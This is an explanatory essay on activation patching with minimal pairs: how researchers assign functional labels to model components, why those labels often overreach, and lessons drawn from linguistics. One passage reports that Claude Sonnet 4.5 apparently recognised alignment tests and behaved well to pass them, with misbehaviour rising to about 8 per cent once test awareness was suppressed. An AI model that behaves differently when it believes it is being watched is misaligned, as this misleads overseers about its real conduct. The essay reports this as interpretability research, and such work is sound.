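# Minimal-pair contrasts as evidence for what model components do

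## What a minimal-pair experiment on a model component is

A minimal pair is two inputs designed to differ in only one property. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs, use such pairs to experiment on a network's parts. They run a language model on both inputs, copy the numbers that one part produced in the first run into the second run, and measure how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, they often name the part after the property that differed. For example, if the inputs differ only in whether the subject is "author" or "authors", they may describe the part as one that "tracks the subject's number".

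A component is a part of a model that a researcher can change separately from the rest. Its activation is the set of numbers it produces on a given input. A functional label is a short description of what a component does. Activation patching is copying an activation from one run of the model into another. Some papers call this "interchange intervention" or "causal tracing".

### How a transformer scores the next token

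The transformer is the standard design for large language models. It takes a stretch of text and scores every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, each vector has 768 numbers. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 of them (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

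Every layer contains a set of attention heads and a small feedforward network, called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each of these computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. The vector at any depth is therefore a running sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of the earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running sum, the residual stream, as the channel through which all layers communicate.

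An MLP works on one token position at a time. Only attention heads carry information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, 144 in all. To compute its output at position *i*, a head first compares a "query" vector from position *i* with a "key" vector from every position *j* up to and including *i*. It converts the resulting scores into positive weights α that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then takes a "value" vector *v* from each position, adds the values up in proportion to the weights, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix *W*:

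output at *i* = (Σ α*ᵢⱼ* *vⱼ*) *W*, summed over all *j* ≤ *i*

In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a head at "cabinet" that puts most of its attention on "keys" copies some information from that word, perhaps that the subject is plural. The attention pattern alone is not enough to tell what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues point out that separate matrices determine where a head reads from and what it copies. Two heads with identical attention patterns can therefore add different information to the residual stream.

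At the last position, an "unembedding" matrix converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Because the softmax is exponential, the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits, so a difference of 4 means odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1. Researchers mostly measure this logit difference. It suits the running sum because, apart from a rescaling step before the unembedding, whatever a component adds to the stream also adds some amount to the logit difference. A component can also affect the difference indirectly, by changing the inputs to later components.

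### Swapping one activation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure using an example about two landmarks. They ask which components help the model continue "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in", the source prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", the destination prompt, and record the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
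3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value saved in step 1. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes as usual.
4. Compare the logit difference in the patched run with the one in step 2.

If the two prompts break into different numbers of tokens, a given position in one run has no clear counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, avoid the problem by swapping in words of equal token length. They also give the usual formula for the result. Write LD for the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Then:

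patching effect = LD(patched) − LD(destination)

normalised effect = [LD(patched) − LD(destination)] / [LD(source) − LD(destination)]

The normalised effect is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it moves the model all the way to its behaviour on the source prompt. Most components fall in between. The following numbers are invented, for a single attention head:

| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference |
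|---|---|---|---|
| Destination: "The Colosseum is in" | 15.0 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Source: "The Louvre is in" | 10.0 | 15.0 | −5.0 |
| Patched: Colosseum prompt, one head from the Louvre run | 13.6 | 12.3 | 1.3 |

The patching effect is 1.3 − 4.0 = −2.7. The difference between the two ordinary runs is −5.0 − 4.0 = −9.0. The normalised effect is therefore −2.7 / −9.0 = 0.30, so this head accounts for 30 per cent of the change caused by switching the landmark.

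The patched model still prefers "Rome", but by odds of about 4 to 1 instead of 55 to 1. Recording only the top answer would have missed the head's effect, which is partly why Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of components that raise all city names equally. However, it can change because one answer's logit rose or because the other's fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately. In the invented example, the logit for "Paris" rose by 1.3 and the logit for "Rome" fell by 1.4.

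A researcher normally repeats the third run for every head or every MLP layer and plots the effects as a map of the model. The normalised effects need not add up to 1, since a late head may only pass on what an early one contributed. Larger patches have larger effects. Lincroft and colleagues have a browser tool that lets people without a technical background run such experiments. In one of their examples, copying the whole residual stream at one position in layer 20 from an Eiffel Tower prompt changes the answer to the Colosseum prompt from "Rome" to "Paris". That vector contains everything the earlier layers have written at its position, so patching it reveals much less about any single component. The direction of the copying, from Louvre to Colosseum or the reverse, also matters.

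### Why researchers use a partner prompt

Ablation is a simpler intervention (a deliberate change to an activation during a run). The researcher replaces the activation with zero or with its average over many inputs, then observes what the model does worse. But an ablation can disrupt many different functions. "The Colosseum is in" is in English, is about a particular landmark, and calls for a location. Removing a head that keeps the model writing English might well lower the score of "Rome", and the ablation would then group that head with the ones that deal with the Colosseum.

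When the Louvre prompt is the partner, swapping that head's activation between runs changes almost nothing, because both prompts are in English and the activation should be much the same in each. Only components whose activations differ between the two prompts can show an effect. The pair varies the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question fixed, and the researcher does not need to know how the model handles either fixed property.

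A second reason is that later layers can process an activation from a real prompt. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a component's average activation. Random noise may cause a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small: adding noise to the subject's vectors, and replacing the subject with a similar one. With noise, the effect of the MLP layers had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur on ordinary text, and they recommend replacement.

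What the experiment asks depends on the partner. Heimersheim and Nanda give three pairs built on the same landmark:

| Pair | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" / "The Louvre is in" | The landmark | The language and the type of question |
| "The Colosseum is in" / "Il Colosseo è dentro" | The language | The landmark and the fact about it |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" / "The Colosseum is in the country of" | Which fact the prompt calls for | The landmark and the language |

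The competing answers change with the pair. "Rome" against "Paris" doesn't work for the last pair, where the obvious comparison is "Rome" against "Italy". A head that helps to select the kind of fact, but carries no information about which building the sentence mentions, might score near zero in the first experiment and high in the third. An effect of zero means only that a component is insensitive to the difference being tested, and it may still affect the output in other ways.

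### Where the method came from

The procedure comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for finding the intermediate steps through which a cause has its effect. In the standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug therefore affects their health both directly and through the aspirin.

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in language models by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin plays in the earlier example. In their worked example, after "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures were 31.5 and 2.4 per cent, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is the relative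 change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure how much of this effect passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and computed the relative change in the ratio, which they call the indirect effect. This is activation patching with a different metric, since the logarithm of such a ratio is a logit difference.

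The effects were concentrated. In a related experiment on pronouns, changing the attention weights of 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing those of all 144.

A year later, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method to grammar in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They changed the number of a sentence's subject and measured how much of the effect on the verb passed through each neuron. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a very short example of such a pair, "The manager" and "The managers", with "is" and "are" as the competing answers. Finlayson and colleagues used six sentence structures, from "The athlete confuses" to sentences with a whole clause between subject and verb, and sampled 300 prompts for each. In GPT-2 they found two mechanisms for agreement, one of them active only when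 the subject and verb are adjacent. They tried the same swap on attention heads and got no consistent, interpretable result. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) continues this line of work and includes individual heads among the units it considers.

### Indirect object identification

Results were clearer for attention heads on another task, indirect object identification (IOI). A reader who sees "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" will expect "Mary" next. John, the subject, appears twice in the text, and Mary, the indirect object, appears once.

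In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model assigned a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3 per cent of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. They then looked for a circuit, a set of connected components that would explain the behaviour, and arrived at 26 attention heads in seven classes. On their account, the circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

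Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Starting from an IOI sentence, they replaced the activation of one head at a time with its activation on a sentence with three unrelated names (one of several possible partners), and let the change affect the logits directly but not through other heads. Swapping the activation of any of three heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 by layer and head, caused a large drop in the logit difference, which showed that these heads mattered. Wang and colleagues then looked at the heads' attention patterns, found an average weight of 0.59 on the indirect object, and guessed that the heads copy whatever name they attend to. Based on this guess, they called them **name mover heads**.

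They then tested the guess. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). They also passed the vectors of names through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended only to that name. The same name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

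Swapping the activations of two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead raised the logit difference. These **negative name mover heads** attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to. It is unclear why a model would learn to do this. Wang and colleagues speculate that it hedges the prediction, which would lower the training loss when the model is wrong.

Wang and colleagues then asked why the name movers favour Mary over John. They repeated the swap but let it affect only the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where those heads attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had notable effects. Swapping all four together shifted the name movers' attention away from Mary and towards the first "John". In the ordinary run, these heads therefore reduce attention to the subject, so they are called **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject). They attend mostly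 to the second "John" and pass on both which name it is and where it first occurred, though position has more influence.

The remaining classes are duplicate token heads and induction heads, which both detect that a name has occurred before; previous token heads, which the induction heads rely on; and backup name mover heads, which take over when the regular name mover heads fail. Researchers still use the task and the labels. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies what happens inside GPT-2 small when it gets an answer wrong, uses IOI because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and the results can be compared with an existing account of the circuit.

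## The inference from a contrast to a functional label

Suppose a researcher copies one attention head's activation from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager". The logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" falls sharply, and the researcher reports that the head tracks the subject's number. The measurement covers one head, one pair of prompts and two candidate words. The label covers whatever the head does whenever the model reads a subject. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

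1. The two prompts differ only in the property that the label names.
2. The shift in the output measures what the head contributes in an ordinary run.
3. The reported examples and components are representative of those the researcher could have tested.
4. The head does the same thing on other inputs, and the label omits nothing important that it does.

If all four are true, the head has the function, but any one can be false while the others are true. "Managers" differs from "manager" in spelling as well as in number, so a head that responds to spelling could produce the same shift. A transplanted activation can affect the output through a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary text. A researcher who tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports only the largest effect has partly selected for chance variation. A head that tracks number in two-word prompts may stop doing so when a clause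 separates the subject from the verb, or may mostly do something unrelated to grammar.

Wang and colleagues went some way towards filling this gap for the name mover heads, by testing separately whether those heads copy names.

### Five claims behind one sentence

"The head tracks number" can express claims of very different strength. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks five kinds of claim from weakest to strongest. Applied to the head in the example, they are roughly these:

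| Claim | What it means for this head | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Its activation differs between singular and plural subjects | Record activations |
| Decodability | A simple classifier can read the subject's number from its activation | Train the classifier and try it on new sentences |
| Intervention effect | Changing its activation changes the scores of "is" and "are" | Patch or ablate the head |
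| Specific contribution | It matters more for agreement than for other tasks, and more than comparable heads do | Repeat the intervention on other tasks and on matched control heads |
| Mechanistic role | It takes the number from the subject and passes it to the components that choose the verb | Trace what the head reads, what it writes and what uses the result |

Patching within a minimal pair supports the third claim, while a functional label usually states the fifth.

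A classifier can decode information from an activation even if the model never uses that information, so decodability alone does not show what the activation does in the model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore adopts three conditions from earlier work by Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information, and if patching the information in can make the model treat an input as having the property when it does not. The swap from "The managers" bears on the third condition because it seems to make the model treat one manager as several. It is still unclear whether the swap changed how the model represents number or something else that varies with number.

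In practice, a component can meet some of these kinds of evidence and not others. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One test used sums with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Setting five heads to zero lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on the other tasks. A classifier could identify the type of task from the heads' activations. After an ablation, restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage. Many researchers would have given the head a functional label on this evidence.

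Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. If the head carried the instruction to add, this should have made the sum a more likely answer. The sum's log-probability rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The swap had moved something about the prompt in general, so the label "add" was wrong.

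No head that Quirke tested in this way gave a clean transfer, although the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also had no example of a real model's head known to carry such an instruction, so it is uncertain whether the test would have detected one. This uncertainty doesn't affect the clock-time case, because the swap did have an effect there and the control explains it.

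### Pearl's three levels

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level.

- **Association** concerns what goes with what when nobody interferes. Do the head's activations differ between singular and plural subjects?
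- **Intervention** concerns the effect of a deliberate change. If a researcher changes the head's activation, do the scores of "is" and "are" change, on average over a set of prompts?
- **Counterfactual** claims concern one particular case. The model has just answered "is" to this prompt. Would it have answered "are" if the head's activation had been different?

Classifiers and attention patterns give evidence of association, while activation patching gives evidence about the effects of intervening. Joshi and colleagues use head 9.6, one of the name movers, as an example. Patching its activation supports the claim that intervening on the head changes the model's answers under the tested conditions, but doesn't show that the head is *the* mechanism for indirect object identification, since other routes may produce the same answer.

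The boundary between the second and third levels is less clear in a neural network than in medicine. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt and change only one activation, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The second run seems to show the counterfactual directly, but Joshi and colleagues reply that a counterfactual also needs a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. They list as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. The answer matters little for functional labels, because even a perfect counterfactual covers only one run and, by their own account, would not establish that a layer "encodes location".

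Papers often use stronger words than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the level of claim that each method supports with the level that the wording suggested. The wording was at a higher level in 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5 per cent). In a typical case, a paper described a patching result with "encodes" or "the circuit".

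This figure measures wording and is weak evidence of whether the findings are sound. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, and its agreement with six other models was moderate. The coding rules also put "encodes" at the top level even if an author meant only "is decodable". When Joshi and colleagues excused claims that rested on such conventional phrases, the share fell to 47 per cent.

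### Labels that the evidence cannot separate

Choosing the right level doesn't guarantee a single answer. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an **equivalence class** if the available interactions with the model cannot distinguish between them. A quantity is **identifiable** up to such a class if the evidence determines which class is correct, but not which hypothesis within it. They illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal which one is magnetised, but testing them with a magnet will.

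If every prompt pair in an experiment contrasts a singular noun with its plural, such as "manager" with "managers", the experiment cannot distinguish a component that tracks number from one that responds to any change in the form of the noun. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a label applies to a component together with the contrast that produced the label. In their example, the honest texts in a data set also happen to be formal, so a feature that separates them from the rest could equally well be labelled "formality".

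A **likelihood ratio** puts a number on how well a result separates two explanations:

likelihood ratio = P(result if explanation A is true) / P(result if explanation B is true)

A ratio of 1 means the result gives no reason to prefer either explanation. The odds of A against B after the experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio.

The example has three possible explanations of what the head does. Its probabilities are invented, and "shift" means any large change, up or down, in the logit difference between "is" and "are".

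| Explanation | P(shift), "The manager" / "The managers" | P(no shift), "The manager" / "The director" |
|---|---|---|
| The head tracks number | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| The head responds to any change of noun form | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The head is irrelevant to the verb | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Suppose a researcher swaps a head's activation between "The manager" and "The managers" and sees the model's output shift. If the shift has a probability of 0.9 when the head tracks number and 0.05 when the head is irrelevant, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, which is strong evidence that the head matters. But if the shift is just as probable when the head responds to any change of noun form, the ratio between that hypothesis and "tracks number" is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so the result doesn't favor either one.

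Suppose that before the experiment the researcher gave each of the two labels a probability of 5 per cent and irrelevance 90 per cent, since most heads have little to do with agreement. Multiplying each of these by the probability of the result under that explanation gives 0.045 in all three cases, so each explanation now has a probability of one third, and the researcher's preferred label is still more likely to be false than true despite the dramatic result.

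More pairs of the same kind don't solve the problem. If the researcher tests a hundred singular-plural noun pairs and sees a shift every time, the ratio between the two labels is 1 multiplied by itself a hundred times, which is still 1. If the hundred results are reasonably independent, irrelevance becomes extremely unlikely, and the two labels then have a probability of 50 per cent each. The researcher still has no reason to prefer "number", even though the result looks far more secure than it did after the first pair.

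A control pair that changes the noun but keeps its number can distinguish "tracks number" from "responds to any change of noun form". The researcher swaps the head's activation between "The manager" and "The director" and sees no shift. The likelihood ratio in favour of the number label is 0.95 / 0.1 = 9.5, which raises its probability from 50 to about 90 per cent. If the control had produced a shift, the ratio would have been 0.05 / 0.9, or 1 to 18, and the probability would have dropped to about 5 per cent. Quirke's clock-time experiment had a result similar to this second outcome.

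The control rules out only the rival explanations it tests. A head that detects a final "s" would also shift the output for "managers" but not for "director", so the ratio between that label and "tracks number" is still 1. Separating the two labels requires another pair, such as "The child" and "The children". Measuring the direction of the shift can also help. A head that merely reacts to change has no obvious reason to favour "are" after a plural noun, so a consistent shift in that direction would count against that explanation, but not against the final "s" explanation.

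In real experiments nobody knows these probabilities, and a researcher can't compute a ratio for a rival nobody has thought of. The calculation still helps with planning. Before running another hundred pairs, a researcher can ask which rival label would lead to a different result.

### How many rivals there are

In very small networks, researchers can count the possible explanations of the network's behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They examined every possible subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had 536 interpretations on average, where an interpretation assigns a logical operation to each neuron. That makes about 45,500 explanations, most of them incompatible with one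 another.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. This swapping method is close to activation patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so researchers may face less ambiguity in them than in the XOR networks.

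Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits with different structures that do the same job in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that its alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident.

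A label can be correct even when there are alternative explanations. If two different sets of heads can each move the right name to the output, "name mover" may accurately describe the heads in both, but the claim that one set is the only mechanism is false. Having several interpretations of the *same* component is a more serious problem for the label, because if they are incompatible, at most one can be right. Most of the 45,500 explanations arise from these multiple interpretations.

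### Whether papers state their premises

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that authors should list the assumptions behind a causal claim, as economists do, and say what would count against them. They name three assumptions for activation patching: the chosen components include all the causal routes to the behaviour, the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant, and the metric reflects the property of interest.

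Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed such assumptions in part; the other four made no explicit statement. Five treated a measure of success, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, as support for a causal claim without explaining why it would be. Lin and Liu summarize the problem as "validation is not identification," meaning that a circuit can reproduce the output and still be the wrong explanation of how the model produces it. In an extension to 30 papers, two coders again found no section on identification assumptions.

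The audit is weaker than these counts suggest. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers to cover several methods, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. Only one person coded those papers. The coders of the 30 papers worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. They would rarely have been able to see a section in the body of a paper, so "none of 30" adds little to "none of ten". The two coders also agreed poorly on how far the papers disclosed their assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a success measure for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

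The lack of a section on assumptions also doesn't show that they went unchecked, and some of the ten papers did discuss theirs. Even a paper that lists its assumptions can leave some out. Lin and Liu's three assumptions for patching correspond only to the second premise and part of the fourth, so a paper could state and satisfy all three, yet use prompts that differ in two ways or report only its most striking heads.

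### Whether a useful finding needs a unique explanation

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this much precision. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team now judges methods by results on concrete tasks.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent, apparently because it recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations, for this awareness of being tested. When they subtracted the vector during a run, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts. The researchers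 understood very little about how the model recognised a test, but Google DeepMind writes that this "partial understanding sufficed".

The reply is right about claims that describe only the effect of an intervention. "Subtracting this vector raises the measured rate to 8 per cent" is true whatever the vector represents, and it was enough to show that a score of 0 per cent was not reassuring. But treating 8 per cent as the model's rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test depends on the label. It assumes that subtracting the vector removes the suspicion without causing misbehaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind itself describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

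Joshi and colleagues similarly object that success on a test task is evidence about another setting only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail in the other setting. A Google DeepMind team, for example, expected classifiers built on more interpretable features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

Sometimes the choice between explanations doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give identical predictions, so a physicist can use either. "Tracks number" and "responds to any change of noun form", however, give different predictions for "The director". That difference matters to someone who wants to correct a model's agreement errors by editing the head, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the head affects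 agreement after "The managers". Google DeepMind similarly recommends testing an explanation by using it to predict how a small change to a prompt will change the model's behaviour.

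## What linguistics learned about minimal pairs

Linguists used minimal pairs for decades before anyone tested a neural network with them, and they have argued at length about what the pairs prove. The method comes from phonology, the study of how languages organise sounds. There, a minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound and have different meanings, such as "sip" and "zip". This pair shows that [s] and [z] are contrastive in English, meaning that replacing one with the other can produce a different word.

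Phonologists look for minimal pairs with a substitution test. A linguist working on an unfamiliar language takes a word, replaces one sound, and asks a speaker whether the result is another word. If it is, the two sounds contrast. If the speaker hears the same word pronounced slightly differently, the sounds are in free variation there, as when English speakers do or don't release the "t" at the end of "cat". The test fails for sounds that never occur in the same position, which are said to be in complementary distribution. For example, English speakers pronounce the "p" of "pin" with a puff of air and the "p" of "spin" without one. The position determines which they use, so no two English words differ only in the puff.

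One good pair is enough because the claim is only that the choice between [s] and [z] distinguishes two words somewhere in English. Positions where the choice makes no difference would not refute it. In the plural ending, for example, the preceding sound determines whether speakers use [s], as in "cats", or [z], as in "dogs", so they can't use the choice to say something different. "Sip" and "zip" therefore do not support the general claim that [s] and [z] distinguish words wherever they occur.

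A minimal pair also doesn't determine how to analyze the contrast. Italian distinguishes "pala" (shovel) from "palla" (ball) by the length of the "l". Phonologists can describe the long consonant as a double "l" or as an "l" plus a separate unit of length, and the pair fits both descriptions.

Measuring how one patching swap affects "is" and "are" supports only a narrow claim of this kind. "This head tracks number" is a claim about what the head does in general, and phonologists never tried to establish that kind of claim from one pair.

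### From a pair of sentences to a rule

"The cats annoy Tim" is acceptable English and "The cats annoys Tim" is not. A syntactician may use this pair as evidence that verbs agree in number with their subjects, a rule that covers indefinitely many sentences nobody has tested. The evidence is indirect. Schütze and Sprouse (2011) describe acceptability as a percept, like brightness or pain, which researchers can only study through people's reports. A sentence may seem bad because it breaks a rule, or because it is long, implausible or full of rare words.

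For a long time, most of these reports came from the linguists themselves. In *Weak Quantitative Standards in Linguistics Research*, Gibson and Fedorenko (2010) argued that questionable judgements had led to unsound theories, and one of their examples came from Gibson's own doctoral thesis. Someone who hopes a theory is right may judge a sentence differently from someone who doesn't know the theory. Gibson and Fedorenko wanted researchers to test several sentences on several people without linguistic training.

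Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) tested how reliable the informal method had been in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*. They drew 296 sentence types at random from ten years of *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal, and collected judgements from 936 people, who either rated sentences or chose between two. The results agreed with the published judgements 95 per cent of the time, plus or minus 5 points. Mahowald and colleagues repeated the work in 2016, and FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists the repeat as successful. Mahowald's team also found that the published contrasts ranged in size from very large to small or nonexistent.

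Both sides can accept the 95 per cent figure. It implies that most of the published judgements are sound, but does not show which ones are bad. If a theory rests on ten contrasts, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

The figure also gives little reason for optimism about informal practice in interpretability. Any English speaker who reads a syntax paper can check its examples on the spot, which probably weeds out many bad ones, but no reader can check a claim about an attention head that way.

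### Sentences are a sample too

Testing more people does not show that an effect holds across a language if they all judge the same few sentences. The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973 in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Experimenters at the time treated their participants as a sample from a population, but treated their words or sentences as if these were the only ones in the language. Their statistics showed that other people would probably react the same way to the same items, but not that the effect would hold for other items, even though they drew conclusions about the language.

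Suppose *k* sentence pairs go to *n* people. Leaving aside the noise in single answers, the uncertainty of the average effect is roughly:

variance of the average = (variance between pairs) / *k* + (variance between people) / *n*

If both variances are 1, for example, then with 4 pairs and 100 people the standard error (the square root of the estimate's variance) is √(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.51. Raising the number of people to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.50, while raising the number of pairs to 40, with the original 100 people, lowers it to 0.19.

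Tests of language models may need even more sentences than tests of people. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) used a collection with eight sentences for each structure, which differ only in their words. On a common scale, human ratings varied within a set of eight by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The least variable neural model varied by 0.45 and the others by 0.52 to 0.55. For those other models, a researcher needs more than three times as many sentences as for people to get the same precision. The models were small and from the BERT generation, though the variation seemed to grow with more training data.

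### Subtracting a rival explanation

Linguists use a factorial design to deal with a confound that all their test sentences share, since adding more sentences would not remove it. The design varies the property of interest and the confounding property separately and tests every combination.

The standard application is to islands, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot be moved out of. "What does Ben wonder whether Ana sold?" sounds bad, and one explanation is that a "whether" clause is an island. But the sentence also has a long distance between "what" and "sold", and it contains an embedded question, which may be harder to process than a "that" clause. The design separates the three. The ratings below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7:

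| | Question word stays in the main clause | Question word comes from the embedded clause |
|---|---|---|
| "That" clause | "Who thinks that Ana sold the car?" 6.4 | "What does Ben think that Ana sold?" 5.6 |
| "Whether" clause | "Who wonders whether Ana sold the car?" 5.9 | "What does Ben wonder whether Ana sold?" 3.1 |

In the top row, the long distance costs 6.4 − 5.6 = 0.8 points. In the left column, the "whether" clause costs 6.4 − 5.9 = 0.5. If the two costs simply added up, the last sentence would score 6.4 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 5.1. It scores 3.1, so 2.0 points are unexplained. The same number comes from subtracting one difference from the other:

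island effect = (5.9 − 3.1) − (6.4 − 5.6) = 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0

A researcher who had only the minimal pair in the right-hand column would have reported a difference of 5.6 − 3.1 = 2.5, but a fifth of that is unrelated to islands.

The subtraction assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful near the ends. It also rules out only alternative explanations whose effects add up, so it can't rule out one that applies only to the fourth sentence. For some questions that reach into an embedded clause, such as "What did Mary whine that John bought?", *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures* (Poliak, Chen and Gibson, 2025) favours an explanation based on how probable the words and the construction are. Testing that explanation requires more conditions, with verbs chosen for their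 frequency.

### Pairs as tests of language models

In *BLiMP* (2019), Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues turned the syntactician's pair into a test for language models. The benchmark has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, covering 12 areas of English grammar. A program fills templates written by linguists with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000. To score a sentence, a researcher adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to each token after the preceding ones:

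log P(sentence) = Σ log p(*xₜ* | *x*₁ … *xₜ*₋₁)

A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher total probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each set. The majority chose the intended answer on 96.4 per cent of the pairs, and individual judgements matched it 88.6 per cent of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four using counts of word sequences in a large corpus, scored 61.2 per cent.

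A probability is not a grammaticality judgement, so it isn't obvious why this should work. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain it by splitting the probability of a sentence into the probability that someone wants to express a certain message and the probability that the message comes out in this form. If both sentences in a pair are attempts at the same message *m*, the first part cancels:

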